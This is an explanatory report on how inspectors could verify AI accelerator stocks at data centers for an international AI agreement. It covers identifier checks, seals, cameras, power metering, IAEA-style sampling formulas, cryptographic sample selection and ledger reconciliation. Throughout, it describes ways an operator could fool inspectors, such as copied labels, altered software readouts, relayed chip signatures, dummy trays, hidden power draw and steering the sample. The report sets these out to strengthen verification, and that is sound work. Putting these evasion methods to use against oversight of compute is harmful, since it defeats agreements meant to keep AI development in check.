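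Financial auditors have long checked stock against records in both directions. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501 Audit evidence*, a standard from the British audit regulator that took effect in December 2010, gives an example of test counts in which auditors trace some items from the company's count records to the stock and others from the stock to the records. A teaching case in McGraw Hill's *Willis & Adams International* calls the check that starts in the warehouse a "floor to sheet" test, which mainly tests completeness, meaning that the list leaves nothing out. Starting from the list tests existence, meaning that the listed items are real.

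A data center's staff could count all the chips while inspectors watched and tested a sample. Auditors usually check a company's stock in a similar way, without counting all of it themselves. Under the FRC auditing standard, they evaluate the company's counting instructions, watch its staff count, inspect the stock and perform their own test counts. Afterwards they check the final records.

The comparison with auditing has limits, though. A company that wants to look richer has a reason to overstate its stock, so its auditor pays close attention to whether the listed items exist. An operator that wants to evade an AI agreement could gain from listed chips that are missing or unlisted chips that are present, so inspectors would have to take both tests equally seriously. Unlike most auditors, they would also face an opponent with a government's resources.

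### Labels, readouts and open servers

Inspectors can read an identifier in several ways, and the ones that prove more also interrupt more work.

| Reading | Interruption | What it establishes | How an operator could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on a rack or tray | None | A label with that number is on the equipment | Copy the label |
| Readout from management software | Little or none | The software returned that number | Alter the software or the stored number |
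| Signed reply from the accelerator | Short | Something that holds the chip's secret key replied | Extract the key, or relay the reply from elsewhere |
| Marking on a board | Tray out of service | A board with that marking is in the tray | Re-mark the board, or change the accelerators on it |
| Marking on an accelerator | Tray out of service, cooling plate removed | A package with that marking is on the board | Re-mark a different package |

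Checking labels is the quickest method, but it proves only that the labels are present. US prosecutors allege that smugglers put serial-number stickers on dummy Supermicro servers to satisfy inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check labels for tampering and probe the equipment to make sure it works.

Software can read the identifiers while the machines are running. Nvidia's standard management tool lists the serial number of each accelerator in a server. Most servers also contain a management controller, a separate computer that can identify the boards even when the main processors are off. Monitoring services such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can gather information from many machines at once, so inspectors could in principle compare an entire hall with the list in minutes.

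The operator controls the machine that produces the readout, so an altered program could return whatever number the inspectors expect. Inspectors who bring their own laptop can trust its screen, but the number on it still comes from the operator's server.

A signed reply is harder to fake. The inspectors send a random number, and the accelerator signs it with a secret key that should exist only inside that chip. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting this key as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracted it could answer from anywhere. Even if nobody has extracted the key, a dummy tray could pass the number over the network to the real chip at a secret site. Inspectors could catch this by disconnecting the tray from the network before sending the number, or by switching the tray off and seeing whether the replies stop.

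Opening a tray to read the markings on the accelerators takes time and could damage expensive hardware. The markings also aren't conclusive, since someone could have re-marked a cheaper processor. A speed test would help, because a cheaper processor can't complete a known calculation as quickly as the real accelerator.

Inspectors would probably do best to run the easier checks, of label, readout and performance, on every chip in the sample and open only a few trays, again chosen at random. An operator would then have to fake all three for each dummy chip and would still risk inspectors opening its tray.

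### Mismatches, storerooms and spares

Inspectors should record each mismatch before anyone tries to explain it. The record would give the position, the expected identifier, the identifier found, a photograph if the operator allows one, and the names of those present. The operator could attach an explanation but shouldn't be able to edit the frozen list to remove the mismatch. Inspectors could also seal the equipment until both sides have investigated.

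Missing and undeclared identifiers are the obvious mismatches. A declared chip in the wrong rack is probably less serious, though a site with many misplaced chips has poor records and will be harder to check next time. Two chips with the same identifier would be more worrying, since somebody may have copied the number to pass off an undeclared chip as a declared one. A sample will rarely include both chips. Software readouts from the whole site are more likely to find them, if the operator hasn't altered the software.

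Inspectors visit the storerooms last on their walk, but the chips there take the most handling per chip. A spare accelerator in a box isn't connected to anything, so inspectors can't read its identifier through software. They have to open the box, and they may have to plug the part into a test server to learn whether it is genuine. Spares are also the easiest chips for an operator to show at two of its sites, since a van could carry the same set from one to the other. Inspectors could arrive at both sites on the same day, or put numbered seals on the boxes at the first site and check for them at the second.

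Some listed chips will legitimately be elsewhere, such as at a repair workshop. Inspectors can't count these as present. They can only record where each chip is supposed to be and pass its identifier to whoever inspects that site.

### Keeping a count valid between visits

Without further measures, inspectors can no longer rely on a count once they leave. Seals and cameras can keep the count valid for longer, which nuclear inspectors call maintaining continuity of knowledge. For example, if inspectors check the contents of a rack, seal it and find the same seal unbroken six months later, they have good reason to think the same chips are still inside.

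*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the IAEA's seals as a precedent for inspecting AI hardware. Each seal has its own identifier and is designed to show tampering, and inspectors examine it on their visits. According to Baker, the IAEA verified 25,000 seals in 2019 and 2020.

Seals would suit boxes of spares well, but they would suit working racks less well. If each of 1,390 racks had one seal and technicians opened each rack three times a year, they would break more than eleven seals a day. If each of the eighteen trays in a rack had its own seal, a repair would break only one of them, but inspectors would have to apply and check about 25,000 seals. In either case, the operator would have to log each broken seal and give a reason for the work.

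Cameras can keep watch while a seal is off. In Scher and Thiergart's low-tech version of chip tracking, inspectors count the chips and then install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay in the data center. Cameras at the doors and over the repair bench would show whether a tray went out and whether one came back. They probably couldn't show whether it was the same tray with the same accelerators, so someone would still need to read the identifiers before a new seal went on.

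If a camera failed for an hour or a seal broke without explanation, inspectors would need to recheck the chips that somebody could have reached in that time. Chips behind intact seals would still count as verified. This would take much less work than starting again, but it relies on the first check having been right. If inspectors had sealed a rack of dummies believing they were real chips, the count would remain wrong even if the seal stayed intact.

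In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya calls seals and cameras a helpful layer of defence. But he doubts that full protection against tampering by a highly capable government will be available soon, if ever. His design also assumes continuous monitoring of who enters a data center and which devices they touch, perhaps with vetted guards. That would be far more secure than visits twice a year, but companies and governments would find it much harder to accept.

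### Checking the count against the power bill

Electricity offers a check that doesn't depend on identifiers at all. Running chips use a lot of power, so a site that draws more than its declared chips can explain may have others. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) starts from a simple model of this:

site power = fixed overhead + power used by AI work

To find undeclared chips, inspectors would estimate both terms from the declaration, subtract them from the meter reading, and look at what remains. The more accurate the estimate, the smaller the hidden stock they could find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a site with 100,000 declared H100s uses 120 megawatts when busy.

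Suppose inspectors can predict that load with a standard deviation of 2%, or 2.4 megawatts. To keep false alarms to 5%, they would set their threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the expected load. For a 95% chance of detection, the hidden chips would have to raise the load by twice that, or 3.29 standard deviations:

3.29 × 2.4 MW ÷ 1.2 kW ≈ 6,600 chips

The smallest stock inspectors could reliably detect is about 6.6% of the declared stock. At their rated speed, 6,600 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under two days. With an uncertainty of 5%, the smallest detectable stock would rise to about 16,000 chips.

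The 2% is an assumption, and possibly an optimistic one. Baker and colleagues cite a report from Meta that the speed of its Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. That figure measures computing speed rather than power, and it comes from a single steady job. A data center that answers customers' requests could have much larger swings between day and night. Inspectors could smooth these out by averaging over many days, but that wouldn't remove a constant error in their estimate.

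An operator could also free up power for the hidden chips by slowing down the declared ones. Baker and colleagues note that chips can run at anywhere from less than 1% to around 90% of their theoretical computing rate, and that there is no simple way to work out the rate from outside measurements. If 10,000 declared chips sat idle while the operator claimed they were busy, several thousand hidden chips could use the power saved, and the site's meter would show nothing unusual.

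More meters would help. Baker and colleagues suggest putting one on the power supply to each server, protected by cameras and tamper-evident packaging, to measure how long declared chips are active. Inspectors could also use these meters to look for undeclared chips, by comparing the total of the readings with the power entering the site. They would no longer need to know how hard the declared chips are working, because the difference should be cooling and electrical losses. Suppose these come to 20 megawatts, inspectors can predict them to within 1 megawatt, and meter errors add another 0.5. The combined standard deviation is about 1.1 megawatts, and the smallest detectable stock falls to roughly 3,100 chips.

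As *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out, an operator can also avoid the meter by generating its own electricity off the grid, so inspectors would have to look for generators and fuel deliveries on their walk. Batteries can disguise the pattern of demand over minutes or hours, but they have to recharge, so they can't hide energy use over a month. Inspectors can't count spares by measuring electricity, because a chip that isn't plugged in uses no power.

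Research on this is at an early stage. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats how well power measurements can limit hidden computation as an open question, and derives a conservative upper bound on how much a given power record would allow. Wasil and colleagues are more optimistic about estimating computation from energy use, but they too expect that coarse measurements may detect only large violations. On the figures above, power accounting could expose an undeclared hall but would miss an undeclared rack.

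### Secrecy

An operator could reasonably object that inspectors would learn more than serial numbers. They might see how the network connects the racks, which customers rent them and how much of the site is idle as they walk through the halls. A hostile inspector could even plant a device that copies data.

Inspectors need little access to read labels. Electronic readings are more convincing, but they involve closer contact with the machines that hold a company's code and model weights. If the inspectors connect their own reader, the operator may fear that it contains malicious software, but the inspectors would have little reason to trust a reader supplied by the operator. The two sides could agree on a design, bring several identical copies, and randomly pick one to use and another for the operator to take apart.

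Under managed access, a practice from arms control, the host can limit what inspectors see as long as they can still do their job. Wasil and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, with enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run but not enough to reveal exactly what the chips are doing. At a data center, staff could switch off screens, hide customers' names and cover network equipment, leaving only the serial labels visible. But a cover large enough to hide a network switch could also hide a server, so inspectors would need some way to check underneath, such as a brief look with the cables masked.

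Cankaya also suggests that the host could insist on inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch one another, and that sensors left behind could be limited to sending an alarm, so they transmit nothing about normal operations.

Baker argues that, with preparation, these concerns would be no worse than those that states accepted in nuclear inspections, where inspectors and their equipment also came close to sensitive information. But a stolen copy of a model's weights is ready to run, whereas a stolen reactor design still has to be built, so data center operators may insist on more protection than nuclear plant operators did.

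### Interruption

Inspections also take chips out of use. Baker supposes that a serious violation would require 10,000 chips for a year, so inspectors would need to examine about 0.023% of all chips annually. He assumes that each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day, which means losing about 0.006% of the available chip time. To detect a violation one-tenth as large, inspectors would have to examine ten times as many chips, and the loss would be only about 0.06%.

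The figure of 100 chips seems plausible even though a tray in an NVL72 rack holds only four. Thousands of accelerators often work on one training job, and pulling out a single tray can stop all of them until the job restarts from its last saved state. If a job on 16,000 accelerators took ten minutes to restart, the operator would lose about 111 chip-days. Inspectors could limit the loss by opening all the trays they had chosen from one job during the same stop.

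Avellar and Grunewald consider several alternatives that would send fewer inspectors into the building. In a video walkthrough, an auditor directs a staff member with a camera around the site. They rate this "Medium" for effectiveness, against "High" for a visit in person, because the operator could stage the scene or generate the video with AI. They also give a "High" rating to random return requests, in which a user has to send back particular chips at short notice. This would let inspectors examine the hardware directly without entering a data center. However, a returned chip only proves that the user could retrieve it in time, so the notice would have to be too short to fetch it from a secret site.

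## How many chips or racks must inspectors sample?

Inspectors need to check about 300 chips to detect the loss of one in a hundred, whether the site holds 72,000 chips or 720,000, but they need to check nearly all of them to detect the loss of a single chip. Both figures come from a formula the IAEA developed for containers of nuclear material. The formula takes the number of missing chips that matters as an input, so an agreement would have to set that number separately.

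### The chance of missing every defect

Suppose a data center declares 72,000 accelerators in 1,000 NVL72 racks, but the operator has removed 720 of the accelerators. Some of their places may be empty and others may hold dummies, but assume for now that inspectors recognise either when they check it. Statisticians would call each empty or dummy-filled place a defect.

The inspectors draw entries at random from the declared list and never draw the same one twice. Of the 72,000 entries, 71,280 are sound, so the chance that the first check turns up nothing is 71,280/72,000, or 99%. That leaves 71,999 entries, of which 71,279 are sound. For a stock of N chips with d defects, the chance that n checks miss all of them is the product of n such fractions:

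P(miss) = (N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

This is the zero-defect case of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. To get a sample size out of it, it helps to follow the missing chips instead of the checks. The first missing chip escapes if it is among the N − n chips that nobody draws, which has a probability of 1 − n/N. The second then escapes with a probability of 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on through all d of them:

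P(miss) = (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − d + 1))

The denominators run from N down to N − d + 1. If we replace each of them with the middle value, N − (d − 1)/2, the d factors become identical. Setting their product equal to b, the accepted chance of missing everything, and solving for n gives:

n = (N − (d − 1)/2) × (1 − b^(1/d))

The IAEA (1982) gives this approximation in its *Safeguards Technical Manual*. For a 95% chance of detection, b is 0.05. If 720 chips are missing, the first bracket is 71,640.5 and the second is 0.004152. Their product, n, is 297.5, so inspectors have to check 298 chips.

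| Chips missing | Share of stock missing | Checks for 95% detection | Share of stock checked | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 1% | 298 | 0.4% | 457 |
| 72 | 0.1% | 2,933 | 4.1% | 4,459 |
| 10 | 0.014% | 18,638 | 26% | 26,570 |
| 1 | 0.0014% | 68,400 | 95% | 71,280 |

For small samples, inspectors can estimate the number of checks they need by dividing 3 by the missing share, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the site doubled to 144,000 chips, they would need 597 checks to still detect the loss of 720.

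Inspection time rises steeply down the table. If each check takes ten minutes, four inspectors could finish 298 checks in a day and a half, but they would need about 15 working days for 2,933 and about 97 for 18,638. A physical search for ten missing chips is therefore impractical at a site of this size.

The 95% is the chance of finding at least one missing chip if 720 are gone. It isn't the probability that a site with a clean sample has all its chips, which also depends on how likely the operator was to cheat in the first place. A clean sample of 298 is also weak evidence against smaller losses. If 72 chips were missing, inspectors would find at least one only about 26% of the time.

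The IAEA counts a single defect as detection, which keeps the sample as small as possible. But clerical errors also count as defects, so an honest operator with 72 wrong entries in its list would fail this test about one time in four. Inspectors therefore need a procedure for following up on a failed test. The manual suggests checking every item in the affected group, or letting the operator correct its records before another inspection.

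The approximation is good enough for chips. It may call for too many checks but never too few, because the exact chance of missing everything is never higher than the formula implies. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, compared the IAEA's working formula with the exact calculation and found that the exact one saves at most three checks in any case relevant to nuclear inspections. Three extra checks could matter when each one means sending plutonium to a laboratory, but they hardly matter when each one means reading an identifier. Some other approximations are less safe. Wendelberger (2022), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, warns that approximations used in nuclear audits can give sample sizes that are too small as well as too large.

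### Missing chips that sit together

The sample of 298 works however the operator arranges the gaps, because every chip on the list is equally likely to be selected. Inspectors might prefer to sample whole racks and read every chip in them, which saves walking, but then the arrangement matters a great deal.

Suppose the operator has filled ten racks with dummies. (If it had removed the racks, a rack count would show it.) Inspectors who sample whole racks are looking for 10 defects among 1,000, so the formula gives 258 racks, and they would have to read 18,576 chips. Inspectors who sample 298 chips individually would have about the same chance of finding a dummy. They would also visit about 258 different racks, since some racks would come up more than once. The chance is about the same because a single reading is enough to expose a rack full of dummies.

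| Arrangement of the 720 missing chips | Whole racks to draw | Chips to read in those racks | Chips to read if inspectors draw them singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 72 chips in each of 10 racks | 258 | 18,576 | 298 |
| Two trays (8 chips) in each of 90 racks | 32 | 2,304 | 298 |
| One chip in each of 720 racks | 3 | 216 | 298 |

Sampling whole racks works better only when the operator has spread its removals thinly. If one chip is missing from each of 720 of the 1,000 racks, the chance of drawing three untouched racks is 280/1,000 × 279/999 × 278/998, or about 2%. But an operator who knew that inspectors sampled whole racks would have no reason to spread its removals. It would empty ten racks and hope that a sample of three, or even thirty, missed them.

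So inspectors should sample individual chips, then read any others that are easy to reach. When they open a tray to read one accelerator, they can also read the other three, which would raise the total from 298 readings to nearly 1,200. The extra readings would increase the chance of catching 72 scattered losses from 26% to about 70%, but wouldn't help detect racks full of dummies.

Plant-health inspectors have a similar problem with pests that gather in a few boxes of a shipment. An appendix to their international standard ISPM 31, *Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, addresses this with the beta-binomial distribution, which allows the share of infested items to differ between boxes.

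### Checks that sometimes fail

So far, inspectors have recognised every defect they drew. Suppose instead that a check recognises a defect with probability q. A missing chip then escapes unless inspectors both draw it and recognise it, so its chance of escape is about 1 − qn/N. The sample size becomes:

n ≈ (N/q) × (1 − b^(1/d))

If each check catches a defect only half the time, inspectors looking for 720 defects need 598 checks, about twice as many as before. Even if inspectors check every chip once, they miss all d defects with probability (1 − q)^d, where q is the probability that a check catches a defect. This limits the detection probability. If ten chips are missing and q is 20%, the maximum is 89%. If only one chip is missing, the maximum is q.

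This assumes that failures are independent, which is reasonable when a tired inspector misreads a label but not when the forgery is good. If the operator has found a dummy design that passes the label check, all 720 dummies will pass, and checking more labels won't help.

The IAEA's manual assumes that its quick test detects every shortfall above a certain size and none below it. In one example, a fuel plant has 12,000 containers of 20 kg of uranium each, and inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg. An operator could take that much by emptying 75 containers, and a quick test on 470 containers has a 95% chance of including one of them. If the quick test can't detect a shortfall of 20% or less, the operator could avoid detection by taking only 4 kg from each container. But it would then have to open 375 containers to collect 1,500 kg, so inspectors would need to measure only 96 precisely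 for the same 95% chance.

With chips, by contrast, the thorough check needs as large a sample as the quick one. A convincing dummy hides the loss of a whole accelerator, so to defeat a label check, the operator needs only one dummy for each place it would otherwise have left empty. If the 720 dummies fill 180 of the site's 18,000 trays, inspectors have to open 296 trays for 95% detection. Opening 20 would catch the operator only about 18% of the time, though that may still deter it. If each dummy sits alone in its tray, 74 trays are enough. Inspectors who want to open fewer trays would need an easier test that dummies fail, such as a speed test they can trust.

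### Spares, storerooms and other sites

Inspectors would normally split the stock into groups (strata) that need different handling. Suppose the operator also has 1,440 spares in boxes and 720 older chips in a warehouse. To size each group's sample for only part of the 720-chip loss, inspectors would have to guess how the operator had divided its removals among the groups.

The manual's method avoids the guess. Inspectors size each group's sample as though the entire loss had come from that group:

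n(group) = N(group) × (1 − b^(1/d))

This means checking the same 0.415% of every group, which comes to 299 installed chips, 6 spares and 3 from the warehouse. The small samples of spares and warehouse chips are enough. If the operator took all 720 chips from the warehouse, the first check there would expose the loss. If it took 240 from each group, inspectors would probably miss the loss in any one group about a third of the time, but they would miss it in all three less than 4% of the time. In general, a group with d(group) defects escapes detection with probability b^(d(group)/d). When these probabilities are multiplied, the exponents add up to 1, so the total chance of escape is b however the defects are divided among the groups.

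The IAEA tested this on a plant with seven groups of uranium items. Three different ways of dividing a 1,500 kg theft among the groups had a 4.3% to 4.9% chance of escaping detection, against a target of 5%. The manual also treats the problem as a game, in which the diverter picks the division that is hardest to detect and the inspector picks the best response. This gives nearly the same sample sizes, such as 479 containers in the first group instead of 470. The result barely changes if checks cost more in some groups than in others. But if a check is less reliable in one group, inspectors should divide that group's sample size by q, the probability that the check recognises a dummy. For example, if a check recognises half the dummies among boxed spares, they would open 12 boxes instead of 6.

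The method assumes that items within a group are interchangeable. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) points out that this is usually not entirely true of nuclear items, which differ in weight. Chips differ in speed, so an operator could get the computing power of 720 H100s by taking only 288 chips that are two and a half times as fast. Inspectors should put the faster model in its own group and check about 1% of it, rather than 0.4%.

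The same arithmetic applies to many sites if inspectors visit all of them. Across 50 sites like this one, they would check 299 chips at each, or 14,950 in total, and have a 95% chance of detecting 720 missing chips, whether the chips came from one site or several. But if they visited only ten sites and the operator had taken all 720 from one site, their chance of detection could not exceed 20%, even if they read every chip at the ten. This is the same problem as with the ten full racks. They would have to visit 48 of the 50 sites for 95% detection in one round. If they visited a new random selection of ten from all 50 every three months, their chance of reaching the site with the missing chips would pass 95% only after three and a half years.

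Baker applies a similar formula to a hypothetical world stock. His version lets inspectors draw the same chip twice, which makes it slightly cautious:

n = log(1 − p)/log(1 − M/N)

Here p is the detection probability and M is the number of chips needed for a serious violation. For the 72,000-chip site, the formula gives a sample of 299, one more than before. Baker assumes a stock of 2.5 billion chips, which is far above production when he wrote and may never exist, and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting the violation. He estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year in their physical inventories, about a quarter of the larger chip figure.

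### Who picks the chips

These probabilities hold only if the operator can't predict the sample. If it learned the 298 identifiers in advance, it could keep those chips in place and remove the other 71,702. Inspectors who pick whatever is easy to reach are almost as easy to evade, because the operator can put its dummies at the far end of the hall. The plant-health standard classes both convenience sampling and haphazard sampling, where people pick items without a system, as non-statistical methods.

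Letting the operator influence which chips are sampled is just as harmful as letting it know the sample in advance. With 720 chips missing, about one random sample in twenty includes none of them. An operator that supplied the random number could test different numbers on a computer until one produced such a sample. It would have a 95% chance of finding one within 59 tries.

The operator could also influence the sample after the draw by making excuses. A sample of 298 contains about three of the 720 missing chips on average, so if inspectors accept a substitute whenever staff say a chip is running an important job, the operator needs only about three excuses to keep the missing chips out of the sample. Inspectors should therefore wait for the chip they drew or record it as not found. The IAEA lists denial or restriction of access as an example of a possible anomaly, meaning a condition that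 might result from diversion.

It would be simplest for inspectors to draw the sample themselves, and the IAEA's 1982 manual lists a table of random numbers, a pocket calculator or a computer as ways to do so. But the host may suspect that inspectors deliberately chose a particular company's racks, and other governments may suspect them of favoring a friendly host. Both sides would be better off if the sample were drawn using a random number that neither controls.

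The inspectors and the operator can pick a chip at random using sealed envelopes. Each side writes down a number between 1 and 72,000. They open the envelopes together and add the numbers, subtracting 72,000 if the total is higher than that. If the inspectors wrote 51,300 and the operator wrote 40,210, the total is 91,510 and the chip is entry 19,510 on the frozen list. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random and kept it secret until the envelopes were opened, whatever the other side wrote.

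Cryptography provides a better envelope, known as a commitment. It would also let inspectors keep the sample to themselves until they reach each rack:

1. The operator freezes and numbers its list, and gives it to the inspectors.
2. The inspectors choose a long secret random number and hand over its hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from the number but nobody can feasibly work backwards from.
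3. The operator announces a random number of its own.
4. The inspectors combine the two numbers and feed the result into a program that both sides agreed on beforehand, which turns it into 298 entries on the list.
5. They name the chips one at a time during the visit.
6. At the end they reveal their secret number. The operator checks it against the hash and runs the program to confirm that it produces the same 298 entries.

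Neither side can steer the sample, because the inspectors commit to their number first and the operator announces its own without knowing theirs. The inspectors could still abandon a visit if they disliked the draw, so the agreement would need to require them to reveal their number even then. Each side should also generate its number on its own equipment, because an operator that had tampered with the inspectors' laptop might know their number before announcing its own.

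### Shavit's calculation for training runs

Shavit uses almost the same mathematics for a different purpose, to work out how many chips inspectors must examine to catch a forbidden training run. The chips used in that run may be where the operator declared them. In his design, software built into each chip saves, at random moments about once every ten days, a fingerprint of the model the chip is working on. Inspectors look for a chip that holds a fingerprint from a forbidden run, or one that somebody has tampered with to stop it from saving one.

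In each monitoring period, the inspectors have to examine s chips:

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm))) × (Tm/T)

H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number of operations a chip performs per day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips in the stock. H/(aT) is the number of chips the run needs, and dividing by C gives their share of the stock. The next bracket is the chance that a chip saved at least one fingerprint, with f fingerprints a day over a monitoring period of Tm days. Shavit sets both the run and the monitoring period at 30 days, which makes that chance 95%. He aims for 90% detection.

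At the 72,000-chip site, assuming a round figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100, a run of 10²⁴ operations in 30 days would need 386 chips, or 0.54% of the stock. Inspectors would have to examine 452 chips every 30 days, or about 5,500 a year. Raising the chance of detection to 95% would take 587 every 30 days. Detecting that 386 chips were missing, with the same 95% confidence, would take 556 checks. The two numbers are close because in both cases inspectors need to sample at least one of 386 chips. Most of the gap is due to chips that took part in the run but saved no fingerprint.

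Shavit calculates the number of examinations per year for several real and projected training runs:

| Training run | Operations | Stock of 100,000 chips | Stock of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

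Large runs are easier to catch because they use more of the chip stock. An operator gains little by using fewer chips for longer, since each chip then goes through more rounds of inspection. Shavit finds that stretching a run to up to a hundred times its length lowers the detection probability by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely, because the same expected number of fingerprints is spread across more chips.

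He assumes that the operator uses its chips at full speed with no losses. This is cautious, because a real run would need more chips and be easier to find. But his guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint saved before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation. To catch a run as it crosses the limit, inspectors would have to set their threshold at half that limit and examine more chips.

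The main practical difference from a search for missing stock is that Shavit's method needs chips that keep trustworthy records, which Baker and colleagues still treated as an unsolved problem in 2025. To find missing stock, inspectors need only establish that the right chip is there. The advantage of Shavit's method is that the record survives after the run is over, whereas inspectors checking only for missing stock would find nothing wrong if the operator returned a missing chip before their visit. One visit could serve both purposes, because Shavit's inspectors begin by confirming the serial number. The 452 chips they examine each month at this site would also give them about a 99% chance of detecting a shortfall if 720 chips were missing.

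Several companies, perhaps on their government's orders, could each contribute a few chips to a shared training run. Shavit addresses this by treating the world's chips as one stock. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year to catch a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of that size, so the same calculation would require about 2,300 inspectors.

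## How are failures, returns, resales and transfers reconciled with the count?

Inspectors can draw a sound sample only from an up-to-date list, and the list for a large data center changes every day as technicians send away failed boards, suppliers deliver new racks, and owners sell old ones. To reconcile the list with a count, inspectors need a document for every chip that has arrived or left since the last inventory, preferably one that someone other than the operator can confirm.

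### Movements and their documents

The table shows one way to do this, adapted from ordinary stockkeeping and the IAEA's codes for inventory changes.

| Movement | Effect on the site's stock | Documents that should prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Up | Supplier's shipping list and site's receipt, with the same identifiers |
| Failure | None while the chip stays on site | Error log and test result |
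| Return to the maker | Down | Maker's return authorisation, site's shipping list, maker's receipt |
| Warranty replacement | Up, under a new identifier | Maker's notice pairing the old identifier with the new one |
| Refurbishment | Down when the board leaves, up when it comes back | Workshop's job sheet, listing the accelerators on the board before and after |
| Resale | Down, or unchanged if the buyer leaves the chips in place | Confirmations from both seller and buyer |
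| Transfer between sites | Down at one site, up at the other | Shipping list and receipt |
| Destruction | Down | Certificate from a witness who read the identifiers |

A failure alone doesn't change the stock, because the accelerator is still in its rack. Inspectors should find it there with the status "failed". Operators often stop using a chip well before anyone physically handles it. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), Google's engineers cut defective TPUs out of the system with optical switches, which reroute the links between chips, and repair the TPUs later. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) calculates a fault rate of 3.83% for eight-GPU servers, from 160 days of records at a cluster of 2,880 GPUs. If that is the share of servers out of action at a typical moment, a site with 72,000 accelerators in 9,000 such servers would have about 2,760 chips that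 are idle but present. If the operator deleted them from its list while they were still on site, they would become undeclared chips.

Warranty replacements are the easiest movement to record wrongly, because the chip that comes back is not the one that left. A clerk who sees a board go out and a board return may re-enter the old serial number. Refurbishing used equipment for further use or sale can cause the same error at the chip level, when a board returns with its own serial number but different accelerators.

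### Matching the two ends of a movement

Suppose a site sells 720 accelerators and reports all 720 as shipped, but the buyer reports receiving 712. Each company's accounts balance, since the seller's stock fell by 720 and the buyer's rose by 712. The registry can find the eight missing chips only by comparing the two reports, as IAEA staff do with nuclear shipments.

Until the buyer confirms receipt, the registry should keep the chips in an in-transit account under the seller's name. Shavit's rule that the most recent holder is responsible for a lost batch then gives the seller a reason to get that confirmation. The buyer would also find it harder to hide eight chips from a shipment of 720 by reporting only 712, because the seller would object. If the registry accepted the seller's word alone, a company could shed responsibility for any chip by naming a buyer that knew nothing of the sale.

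A receipt without a matching shipment may mean that the buyer has chips the seller never reported selling, or that somebody copied an identifier.

Matching can't expose two companies that agree on a false story, but inspectors who sample their lists can. If the companies report a sale that never took place, the buyer's list includes chips it doesn't have. If they conceal a real sale, the seller's list still includes chips it no longer has. Sampling can't detect missing chips that have left every list, which happens when the owner reports them destroyed or sells them to a holder too small to inspect. Those removals therefore need the strictest controls.

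### A year in the ledger

An invented ledger for a 72,000-chip site shows how reconciliation works.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 72,000 |
| Delivered | +1,440 |
| Back from repair | +500 |
| Sent for repair | −640 |
| Sold | −720 |
| Scrapped | −80 |
| **Book inventory** | **72,500** |
| **Physical inventory** | **72,470** |
| **Difference (the MUF, in nuclear terms)** | **30** |

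The list has 72,500 chips and the count found 72,470, so 30 appear to be missing. Inspectors then compare the identifiers on the list with those found in the count. They discover that 45 listed chips are absent and 15 unlisted chips are present, which leaves 60 discrepancies to explain.

Of the 45 absences, 24 are chips that technicians sent for repair without entering them in the ledger. The true number sent for repair was 664, so the book inventory should have been 72,476. Another 15 are failed chips that the maker kept and replaced under warranty. A clerk entered the replacements under the old numbers, which also explains all 15 unlisted chips. The operator corrects the list by swapping the old numbers for the new ones, which leaves the total unchanged. Six listed chips are still absent, which matches the corrected difference of 72,476 − 72,470 = 6.

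Inspectors shouldn't accept these explanations on the operator's word, because an operator could claim that any missing chip was sent for repair. The workshop has to confirm that it received the 24, and the maker has to produce the notices that pair the 15 old numbers with the new ones. Inspectors can also check the totals. During the year, 664 chips went out and 485 of the same chips came back (500 returns minus the 15 replacements). If no chips were away at the start of the year, the maker and its workshops should be able to account for 179 of the site's original chips, rather than the 140 implied by the uncorrected ledger.

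The totals could easily have hidden these discrepancies. If somebody had put 30 more undeclared chips in the racks, the count would have been 72,500 and matched the book inventory exactly, even though 45 listed chips were absent and 45 unlisted ones were in their place. An inspector who had only the totals would have approved the site. The totals also wouldn't reveal the 15 replacements, which are an innocent error.

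### Interruptions and removals

To judge whether 640 repairs in a year is plausible, inspectors need to know how often accelerators leave a site. Most published figures instead measure how often training stops.

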